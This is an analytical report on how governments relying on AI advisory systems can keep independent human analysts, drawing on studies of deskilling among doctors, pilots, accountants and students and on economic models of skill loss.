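# Keeping independent human analysts in governments that rely on AI advice

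## What is independent analytic capacity, and how far has AI entered government advice?

Governments employ analysts to work out what is happening and tell leaders what will probably happen next. Officials now give part of that work to AI advisory systems, which gather, summarise or assess information and give a decision-maker conclusions or recommendations. The term covers both a chatbot that condenses the foreign press for an ambassador and a system that estimates the probability of a coup. Independent analytic capacity means the people, methods and information sources an agency can use to reach a judgement without the AI whose advice it wants to assess. This capacity costs money, and an agency whose AI performs well will be tempted to cut it.

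Independence here is relative to a particular AI system. An analyst who reads intercepts through a machine translator can still be independent of the system that forecasts coups. But analysts who work from a reading list chosen by the forecasting system are not independent of it, even if they use only pen and paper.

### From raw reporting to a judgement

In *AI and Expertise* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin writes that decision-makers delegate both gathering information and making sense of it to an intelligence service, because they can do neither themselves. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect the enemy's missiles. So the service recruits people with access, photographs launch sites from orbit and intercepts messages. Each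 of these is an information channel, a route by which facts reach an agency. Embassy reporting, inspections and surveys are also information channels, and civilian ministries depend on them more than on spies.

Analysts are responsible for sense-making, which *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) breaks down into detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, choosing between competing interpretations, assessing confidence, bringing out dissent and building consensus. In practice, analysts ask how the source of each report could know what it claims and whether the source has a reason to lie. They set up two or three explanations and look for which one the evidence contradicts most. Colleagues and other agencies then raise objections to the draft. The finished judgement goes to a leader, in the United States often through the President's Daily Brief.

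Analytic standards are intelligence agencies' written rules for how analysts must source, argue and qualify their assessments. According to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, Sherman Kent, Richards Heuer and the other Cold War founders of the method behind these rules understood that analysts are as open to cognitive bias as anyone else.

Leaders see little of this work. Reports leave out the rival hypotheses and the doubts about sources, an omission that The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* criticises at length. Leaders defer to AI when they act on its advice without being able to check it. A defender of this deference can fairly reply that leaders have long treated their human analysts in much the same way. They can add that a well-designed AI tool would let an analyst log every step for a later audit, which the traditional report never did.

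Political pressure can still influence analysts who work independently of AI. Two former US officials and a current one told The Straits Times, in *'Little lily pads'* (2026), that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. Officials also said that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the different agencies. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency participates fully.

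AI changes who could redo an assessment. When people write it, a colleague or a rival agency can go back to the raw reports and reach a different view. Analysts who have an AI interpret the reports are passing on work that was delegated to them, and if every office does this, the state may have nobody left who can retrace the steps. Pfaff describes generative AI as a co-author of analysis because it affects how analysts frame a problem before anyone argues about the answer, and sees the analyst becoming an arbiter of what the machine produces. Pfaff also holds that AI cannot think, but the point about framing does not depend on that claim.

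### Check, fallback and basis for trust

Analysts who can work without the AI are useful to an agency in three ways. They act as a check by finding errors in AI advice while the AI is in use. They act as a fallback by doing the work when the AI is unavailable or nobody trusts it anymore. They also give the agency a basis for deciding how far to trust the AI. Staff who do one of these jobs well may be of little help with another.

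A foreign ministry might use an AI advisory system to estimate every month how likely a neighbouring state is to mobilise its army in the next thirty days. The system reads everything the ministry receives. One month, it returns a probability of 4%, with a two-page explanation that the troops near the border are there for an annual exercise.

The ministry needs one person who knows that army well to do the check. The specialist compares the explanation with the reports underneath it and notices that field hospitals have moved too, unlike in earlier years. The specialist also finds that three press items that seem to confirm the exercise all come from a single defence ministry briefing. The work takes an afternoon and requires deep knowledge of one country, access to the underlying reports and some sense of how AI systems go wrong. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of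 AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues for training of about this depth, with enough AI literacy to judge what the tools produce but without the computing and statistics that their builders need. The specialist is still at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong, and after agreeing with the system for forty months in a row will be inclined to agree again.

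If the AI system fails in the week the troops move, or the ministry has reason to think someone has tampered with it, one specialist cannot read everything. The fallback has to be a team that knows the neighbour's language and which embassy to call, and that can divide up the raw reports overnight and give the minister a judgement by morning. The team needs files and contact lists stored outside the AI. Its assessment may well be worse than what the AI produces on an ordinary day, but that is tolerable because the ministry would otherwise have no assessment that week.

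But a fallback team needs practice, and AI can take practice away from both experienced and new staff. Deskilling is the decline of a person's skill because a machine now does the task. Failure to acquire skill occurs when newcomers never learn a skill because AI does the work that used to teach it. Either could leave a ministry without a working fallback even if its organisation chart stayed the same.

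Deciding how far to trust the system takes longer, and the week of a crisis is too late to start. An evaluator compares the AI's past answers with what happened and with judgements people made before they saw the AI's. If the neighbour mobilises once in ten years, asking every month for a decade yields 120 answers but only one mobilisation, and a system that always answered "no" would be right 119 times out of 120. The evaluator therefore has to rely on more common events, such as call-up notices or cancelled leave, and argue that skill in predicting those carries over to predicting mobilisation.

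This requires someone more comfortable with statistics than basic AI literacy training would make them, and a few analysts who keep forecasting without AI. The evaluator also has to estimate error correlation, which is how strongly two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. If the ministry's analysts and its AI both relied on that one defence ministry briefing, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

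### Adoption by late 2026

*AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint study by an American non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), and an Australian partner, found that many managers of intelligence analysis in the two countries had banned generative AI or severely limited its use. One reason was that they doubted it added anything to what a highly trained specialist could do.

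On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in the writing, and Politico's story, excerpted by OODA Loop in *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, uses the word "autonomous". Neither Defense One nor Semafor gave the report's subject, its readers or any measure of its quality. The coverage is good evidence that the CIA is willing to try AI-generated reports, but it only weakly supports the claim that the agency relies on them.

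The agency's plans give a clearer picture of its reliance on AI. Ellis said that within two years it will have AI "co-workers" on all of its analytic platforms to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to review. Within a decade, Ellis said, officers will manage teams of AI agents. Ellis also said that the co-workers will not do the analysts' thinking and that humans will continue to make the important decisions, as The Decoder reported in *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

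Those assurances are narrower than they seem. Key judgements are an assessment's main conclusions, and writing even a first draft of them involves deciding much of what the evidence means. A president can make every important decision personally while getting every fact behind it from a machine.

Some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, according to a June 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises open-source material and answers questions through a chatbot. At the National Security Agency (NSA), software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts read only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. The article imagines an ambassador asking an AI system for a fresh threat assessment in the half hour before a meeting, and says elements of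 this scenario exist today. It also describes progress as uneven, with rigorous analysis harder to speed up than imagery or translation. A machine can produce a correlation in seconds, but the analyst may then wait days for other agencies to agree to it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the intelligence and defence agencies in June to adopt AI faster and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the NSA plans a new mission centre for AI, due to be fully working in January 2027, and that the CIA has opened an office to deal with technology companies. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with a single process in which all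 three run at once. This would leave fewer pauses in which a person could look at a draft.

The United Arab Emirates decided to make a National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of its cabinet, the Council of Ministers, from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. The same decision put the system on the boards of all federal entities and government companies. By official policy, directors of these companies therefore receive AI analysis of their decisions as they make them. If one system advises both a company and the ministers who oversee it, an error in the system can affect both at once.

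In September the UAE cabinet approved a further system of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and recommend next steps to ministers, according to tbreak's *UAE Cabinet AI Advisor*. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System* reports that an earlier initiative to bring AI into legislative drafting sped up the process by as much as 70%. That figure does not measure the quality of the laws.

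AI use in Britain and Ireland looks more ordinary. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that about a quarter of British civil servants said in autumn 2025 that AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 50% at the Treasury and 48% at the Foreign Office, according to HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*. These are people's own estimates. An official study of Redbox, a government tool, found that it saved time on some tasks but that data analysis took longer. In Ireland, a November 2026 paper for ministers described uneven use, mainly for drafting, summarising and processing documents, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). Even an AI summary for a minister counts as AI advice in the sense used here, because the minister will not see what it left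 out.

### When the advice is about AI

Leaders increasingly need advice on AI itself, including what the next models will be able to do, how far a rival state has got, and what could go wrong. Defense One noted that the CIA has doubled its reporting on foreign technology, and the June memorandum directed the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Director, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October. A task force under Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story that RBC-Ukraine relayed in *У Трампа підготують доповідь про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*. Officials with such a deadline, on a subject that changes every month, have good reason to ask an AI for help.

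*Design sketches* (2026), by the research group Forethought, argues that humanity is heading towards advanced AI with very little understanding of its path, and that progress may become too fast for people to follow. Forethought is hopeful that tools for what it calls strategic awareness could help people keep up, and the paper sketches three of them.

The first tool makes forecasts on demand. A user asks in plain language how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns this into several precise questions, looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for other evidence and returns probabilities with an explanation. The second tool plans scenarios. It simulates the main actors' decisions step by step, with a "game master" system judging the effects. It runs the story hundreds of times and reports which outcomes recur and where a small change would have changed them.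 The third tool is an automated analyst of open sources. When a reader clicks on a news item, it shows the likely incentives behind it, drawn from a database on the people and organisations involved.

Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main early users, and thinks that consulting good enough forecasting systems could become almost mandatory. Forethought also acknowledges weaknesses in these systems. Language models often fail to detect when a question is outside their knowledge, and past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a systematic bias in the game master would affect every run. People who trust such tools too much will make badly calibrated decisions. Forethought therefore proposes tracking and publishing where each system does well and badly, so that people can base their trust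 on its record.

Fast AI progress weakens that answer. By the time a one-year forecast about AI can be checked, the ministry has replaced the model that made it, so the record describes a retired system. Forethought suggests testing models on past events, using training data that stop at a strict cut-off date. This gives results sooner, but few past events resemble rapid AI progress, so evaluators have less to check forecasts against than in the mobilisation example, where the evaluator could count call-up notices.

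The pace of AI development is a problem for human analysts too. What a specialist learned about frontier models last spring is already out of date, and reading faster will not fix that. An agency may therefore need AI just to keep up with the subject, but an AI's assessment of AI is the advice the agency would most want people to be able to check without using AI.

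## Do people lose analytic skill when AI does the work?

Suppose the foreign ministry in the mobilisation example switches its AI off for a week, and its analysts write worse assessments than the ministry's analysts did before it had the system. The experienced analysts may have lost skill (deskilling), or those who joined after the AI arrived may never have acquired it. Everyone may also still be able to do the work but have got out of the habit of trying hard. This kind of over-reliance appears as automation bias while the AI is running, and as low effort for a while after someone turns it off.

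A ministry planning a fallback needs to know why its analysts do worse without AI, because the remedy depends on the cause. Analysts who have only been making less effort should recover within days of having to work alone. Experts whose skills have faded need practice. People who never learned the skills need to be taught, and those who could teach them may have retired.

Each problem also needs a different test. Researchers can show deskilling by measuring the same people before they get the AI and again once they have had time to readjust to working without it. Showing that people failed to acquire a skill requires comparing newcomers who learned with AI against similar newcomers who learned without it. A test given minutes after the AI is removed may only detect a temporary drop in effort.

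### Experienced doctors, pilots and accountants

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021 and then used it only on dates set by a randomised schedule. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after installation. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

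The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects these and other published objections. It adds that an earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from the same class of software, which makes it harder to argue that doctors had come to depend on it.

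The drop was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men. Those five doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, by a rough calculation from these figures. The centre with the highest initial rate also had the largest fall, 12 percentage points. High scorers tend to fall back towards the average when measured again, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the best centres.

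Even if the AI did cause the decline in this study, the most famous one on deskilling, the doctors probably did not forget their skills. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and after the software arrived they still did almost half of their examinations without it. People rarely forget a skill in three months while practising it every week. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which would be over-reliance rather than lost skill.

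A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), fits this reading. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a somewhat different measure from the Polish one.

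| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When the later test took place | While doctors used AI on other days | After removal of the AI | After removal of the AI |

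Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is removed. Their null result is limited, though, because the AI never helped the experienced doctors, who may therefore never have relied on it, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

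*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one on spotting polyps. That task also depends more on visual attention than on reasoning, so the study is an imperfect guide to what happens to people whose job is to assess evidence.

Aviation offers a closer comparison. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though few practised flying with everything switched off.

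The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight in their heads. Without the flight computer, which normally follows the route and shows it on a map, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigation error. Six failed to fly the heading printed on the chart for the aborted landing. None had recently practised navigating this way.

The experimenters also introduced instrument faults after disabling the system that normally reports them. When an altimeter malfunctioned, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked it against the other altimeters. All five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did check. An analyst who finds an AI summary odd but doesn't open the reports it is based on makes much the same mistake.

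Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, and there was no comparison group who had flown without automation, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but not how much automation had weakened them. Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often also made more navigation errors, but this is a correlation across 16 people. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe provides better evidence of forgetting. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them from flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. Those pilots did not fly at all during the four months, whereas most analysts with an AI would still do some of the work.

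The only case here from office work has the weakest measurements. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied an accounting firm of nearly 1,000 people that had used specialised software for seven years to track its clients' fixed assets and their depreciation. This work is intricate in the firm's home country because company accounts and tax returns treat depreciation differently. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its IT, experienced accountants found they no longer knew how to do the task by hand. They had to relearn it on the job.

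The researchers came across this by accident while asking about automation in general. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two managers from the software supplier and an official of the accountants' association. They conclude that growing reliance on the software made the accountants and the firm complacent. Staff paid less attention to what the program was doing and to whether its output made sense, and neither they nor their managers noticed that they were losing skills. One accountant said that with automation you do not start to "contemplate the deep origin of things". The evidence is what people remembered and reported about themselves, since nobody tested their skills before, during or after. It is still hard to dismiss, because the accountants did have to relearn the task.

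### Newcomers who never learn

Researchers can randomise who learns with AI, so the evidence on newcomers is stronger. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran over four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used a GPT-4 chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used a GPT-4 tutor that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*.

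Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than with textbooks alone. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% below those who had never had AI, because many had relied on it too heavily. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

The students were learning new material, so the experiment shows a failure to acquire skill rather than a loss of it. Random assignment and a real exam make the result much more convincing than interviews or before-and-after comparisons. But the experiment lasted only four sessions at one school and doesn't show whether the students caught up later. Students who used the tutor version got far better practice grades than the textbook group but did only about as well in the exam, so a supervisor who looked only at the practice grades would have greatly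 overestimated what they had learned.

Adult professionals can have the same problem when they take up something new. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, published this year, in which software developers used an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Developers randomly assigned access to AI showed less mastery of the library in a later assessment. How they used the AI also seemed to matter, but they chose that themselves, so this finding is only a correlation. An analyst with twenty years on Latin America who moves to the China desk is in a similar position to these developers, who could already program but were learning a new part of their trade. Failure to acquire skill can therefore affect senior staff as well as recruits.

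Data from outside the laboratory are consistent with these experiments, but they are weaker evidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, over eleven quarters since the release of ChatGPT. It compares problems that students can easily hand to a chatbot with problems they cannot, and supervised with unsupervised work. It concludes that generative AI reduced both study time and the knowledge students built. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the conclusion assumes that nothing else changed over that period for the problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot.

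Some results are positive. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 participants in which those who received ChatGPT's worked help in maths had learning gains of 17%, against 1.85% for those who received no help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection software later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than conventionally trained ones. That study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but afterwards they were statistically no better or worse than before.

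These results are compatible if the effect on skill depends on the form of the help. A student who gets a finished answer misses the learning that comes from working it out, while one who gets a hint still has to work out the answer. Similarly, a trainee doctor whose software marks a spot on the screen still has to decide what it is. The CIA's planned AI co-workers will help draft key judgements, which is closer to giving a finished answer. A new analyst who edits such drafts may produce good work from the first month but get little practice in forming a judgement.

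### Effort that drops and may come back

Several 2026 experiments tested people within minutes of taking their AI away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 354 people into two groups and gave them 15 fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and could get the solution by typing "answer?". Both groups then did the last three unaided. The group that had started with GPT-5 available solved fewer of these and gave up more readily. The team found similar effects in further experiments, including one on reading.

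People don't forget how to do fractions over 12 problems, so the result is evidence of over-reliance, not lost skill. Part of the gap may also reflect practice rather than any loss, since the control group had just worked through 12 similar problems and the AI group could skip that work. The experiment also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. A slight drop in a government analyst's persistence would matter little if it lasted ten minutes, but if the analyst uses AI all day, the effect might never wear off.

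*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a board-game experiment in which AI help improved people's play while they had it but made no reliable difference in later rounds without it. Players who had received help still rated their success in the unaided rounds more highly than the control group, which never had AI help. Players with AI who explained their reasoning aloud on at least 40% of their turns did better unaided than the control group, by 1.78 discs per game. But they chose to think aloud, so they may have been better players to begin with.

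Self-selection is an even bigger problem in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which could explain the gap even if the AI harmed no one's skill. In the same study, AI users' scores with the AI overestimated how well they would do without it, while the earlier scores of people who worked alone slightly underestimated their later performance. An agency that appraises its analysts on AI-assisted reports will therefore overestimate how well they would work without AI.

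Over-reliance can also do harm while people are still using the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which imperfect fact-checking advice from a language model made people worse at judging news headlines. Of all these tasks, judging headlines may be the closest to an analyst's daily reading. The harm came from errors in the advice, not from lost skill.

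*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reviews two widely cited studies of AI and thinking and concludes that such studies have not established any decline that persists after people stop using AI. Gerlich found that heavier AI users had weaker critical thinking, but the study measured everyone only once and relied partly on self-reports. People who find critical thinking hard may use more AI. Kosmyna and colleagues followed 54 adults through three short essay-writing sessions over four months. Those who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting their own essays immediately afterwards and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing. People remember less of a text they did not compose, so poor recall alone does not mean they have become worse writers.

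### What carries over to government analysts

None of these studies tested intelligence or policy analysts, so any claim that AI is eroding their skills is an inference from other occupations. This may be partly because few researchers are studying the question. AI researchers have hardly studied how their systems affect users' skills. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss relevant papers, though, and most work on skill loss appears in medical, aviation or education journals.

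Analysis is more like the skills the pilots were weak in than the ones they were strong in. A country specialist keeps in mind who is allied with whom and what normally happens in spring, and notices when a new report does not fit. That is close to knowing where the aircraft is without a map display, and it is the sort of mental skill that the pilots in the 1971 experiment lost within four months. Analysts have an advantage over those pilots, because reading an AI's assessment every morning maintains some of their knowledge of the country. They are probably most at risk of losing the ability to form a judgement from raw reports, which readers of finished assessments no longer have to do.

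The mild or absent effects in colonoscopy may also understate how much skill analysts in a ministry would lose, because AI took over less of the doctors' work. The Polish and Norwegian doctors still steered the camera and examined the bowel themselves, with software that only marked spots on a screen. A system that reads all the reports and drafts the assessment takes away much more practice.

Slow feedback makes a decline hard to see. A colonoscopy centre can calculate its detection rate every month. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that their trial would need 688 examinations per phase in each group of doctors to detect a five-point change. If events clearly confirmed or refuted twenty of an analytic team's judgements each month, the team would need almost three years to collect that many, and another three to find out whether it had got worse. Scoring probabilities instead of right and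 wrong answers would shorten the wait somewhat. But many important judgements never prove clearly right or wrong. For example, a ministry that put the chance of a coup at 15% learns little about its accuracy when no coup happens.

Agencies have quicker signals of an analyst's skill, above all review by colleagues. An experienced editor can tell within a week whether a junior analyst has weighed the sources properly. Review works less well when AI has polished the draft, because the editor sees the machine's reasoning mixed with the analyst's. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which lost ability stays hidden as long as the work remains familiar.

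A better study is feasible. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving teams an AI checking tool in a random order, until all of them have it. Each team would be tested on how well it detects errors without the tool, and the results compared between teams that have had it for different lengths of time. The random order separates the tool's effect from other changes, which the Polish comparison could not do. Agencies are in a good position to run such a study while they are still introducing AI. Once the CIA's AI co-workers are on every analytic platform, the agency will have no teams without AI left to compare.

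For now, an agency has more reason to worry about its recruits than about its veterans. The best experiments show that people learn less when AI supplies the answers, and an agency's recruits are its future experts. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they still partly practise is limited and disputed. An agency could therefore go several years without noticing a problem, while the people who learned the work before AI are still there, and discover only when they leave that the newer analysts are less skilled.

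### Did calculators do any harm?

Earlier technologies prompted similar warnings. Calculators took over long division, and search engines took over much of the work of remembering where to find things. Most people who lost these skills never missed them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the few findings of AI deskilling against a large body of pooled research on earlier technologies that supports the opposite conclusion. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who studied accountants in what is among the clearest examples of lost skill, also accept that some losses are harmless. Typing replaced cursive handwriting and automatic gearboxes replaced manual gear-changing, and keeping up an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one.

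On this view, a ministry that insists its analysts work without AI is like a bank that makes its staff add up columns by hand. The analysts used to spend hours summarising the foreign press or looking for an old report in the archive. If AI does this in seconds, they can spend those hours questioning a diplomat just back from the region, or thinking about what the neighbouring government wants. They might end up with better judgement than their predecessors, even if they are slower at summarising.

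This argument is right for much of analytic work. Few ministries would suffer if their staff forgot how to format source notes or search an archive without software. But the comparison fails for the central task of reaching a judgement. People could safely forget long division because they can check a calculator's answer without it, by using another calculator or multiplying back in a few seconds. An estimate of a 4% chance of mobilisation has no such quick test. To check it, someone has to go through the reports and weigh them, which is the very skill that analysts could lose.

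The argument that AI gives analysts more time for judgement also depends on how they use that time. Cockpit automation was supposed to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight. In the 747 simulator, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Analysts may use their freed hours better than that, particularly if managers give them harder questions, but managers may instead ask for more reports.

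It is hard to know in advance which skills are obsolete. The accounting firm replaced one program with a less automated one only to tidy up its IT, and its staff then needed a skill that nobody had needed for seven years. A government agency that changes its AI supplier could face the same problem.

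## Why would an agency that foresees the loss still let it happen?

The accounting firm lost a skill through inattention. But an agency could also foresee the loss, estimate it correctly and let it happen anyway. Several economic models from 2026 describe how. Such models can show whether losing a skill is worthwhile in given circumstances, but not how common those circumstances are.

### One manager and one analyst

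Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, consider a manager who decides, year after year, how much of a worker's job to do with AI. The worker could be an analyst who writes assessments. The manager wants as much output as possible in total, but counts future output for less than present output. The analyst's output is:

output = (1 − u)S + u(A + BS − Cu)

Here u is the share of the work done with AI, and S is the analyst's skill, with 1 as the highest level this analyst could reach. The quality of unaided work equals S. On AI-assisted work, A is the boost that users get regardless of skill, for example from a system that condenses four hundred cables overnight. B measures how much the user's own judgement counts, and is high if a specialist reworks the system's draft and low if the office sends it up unchanged. C reflects diminishing returns, because each further piece of work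 handed to the AI suits it less well.

An analyst's skill, S, changes each year by r(1 − u − S), where u is the share of work done with AI and r is the speed of adjustment. An analyst who does everything unaided moves towards full skill (S = 1), and one who does a quarter of the work with AI moves towards three-quarters of full skill.

A manager who knows all this may still adopt the AI because the boost arrives on the first day, while the skill loss builds up over years. With r at 0.3 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the manager gives that gradual loss only 75% of the weight of an immediate one. If B is 1, the manager adopts the AI once A exceeds 0.75, but output ends up permanently lower than before adoption unless A exceeds 1.25.

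The table shows what these equations imply when A, B and C are all 1. A 10% discount rate represents a ten-year horizon, and a 33% rate represents a three-year horizon.

| | Manager with a ten-year horizon | Manager with a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 26% |
| Output just after adoption | 11% higher | 19% higher |
| Time until output drops below its old level | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
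| Long-run output | 1.6% lower | 6.9% lower |
| Long-run skill | 12.5% lower | 26% lower |
| Total gain or loss, discounted at 10% | Gain of 0.16 years' output | Loss of 0.03 years' output |

The ten-year manager reasonably accepts a slightly worse future in exchange for several good years. The three-year manager's choice is also rational, since that manager will probably have left before output drops below its old level, but it leaves anyone who cares about the next ten years worse off than if the AI had never arrived. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. It requires a decision-maker who doesn't bear the full long-run loss, since anyone who did could have refused the AI. They mostly have in mind workers whose careers outlast their manager's tenure. In a ministry, the loss falls on later ministers and the public.

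In the model, AI helps weak performers most when B is below 1, so beginners such as new recruits use it more, practise less and come to need it more. If this effect is strong enough, workers who start below a certain skill level end up with no skill, while those above it reach their full potential. This is most likely where expertise takes a long time to build, as it does on a country desk. Caosun and Aral give entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting as an example of a job in which AI could leave workers worse off, but they expect experienced doctors to gain from diagnostic AI.

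These results rest on strong assumptions. Using AI always reduces practice in the model, which rules out tools that teach, like the hint-giving maths tutor. The worker has one skill and never develops others. A and B stay fixed, although AI keeps improving. The AI also never breaks down, so skill is worth only what it adds to everyday output and has no value as a fallback. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that does value skill as a fallback. Keeping people involved when their work is worse than the AI's reduces the firm's output now, but it builds the skill the firm will need if the AI fails.

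*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model without a manager. Workers choose their own effort, and better AI can lower long-run productivity because they try less and so learn less. Productivity can also fall without any loss of skill. If an AI's good answers improve but it still fails just as often, workers make less effort, and the failures can then reduce productivity more than the better answers raise it.

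### Two generations in one organisation

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to an organisation with junior and senior staff. Juniors do the work that follows written procedures, and seniors do the rest. AI makes juniors 49% more productive and seniors 19% more productive, so the organisation cuts junior posts first. Meanwhile, the AI supplier's models gradually learn to do more of the seniors' work. Juniors can become senior only through unaided practice on work that the AI doesn't yet cover.

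In the main scenario, by 2035 juniors do more than half of their work with AI, the organisation produces new seniors at 36% of its 2022 rate, and the wage bill is 21% lower. Output doesn't suffer until 2032, when seniors begin to run short. The organisation fails to do 1.5% of its work properly in 2035 and 9% in 2050. A team that started with ten seniors and about fourteen juniors saves €367,000 in 2035 and loses output worth at least €26,000.

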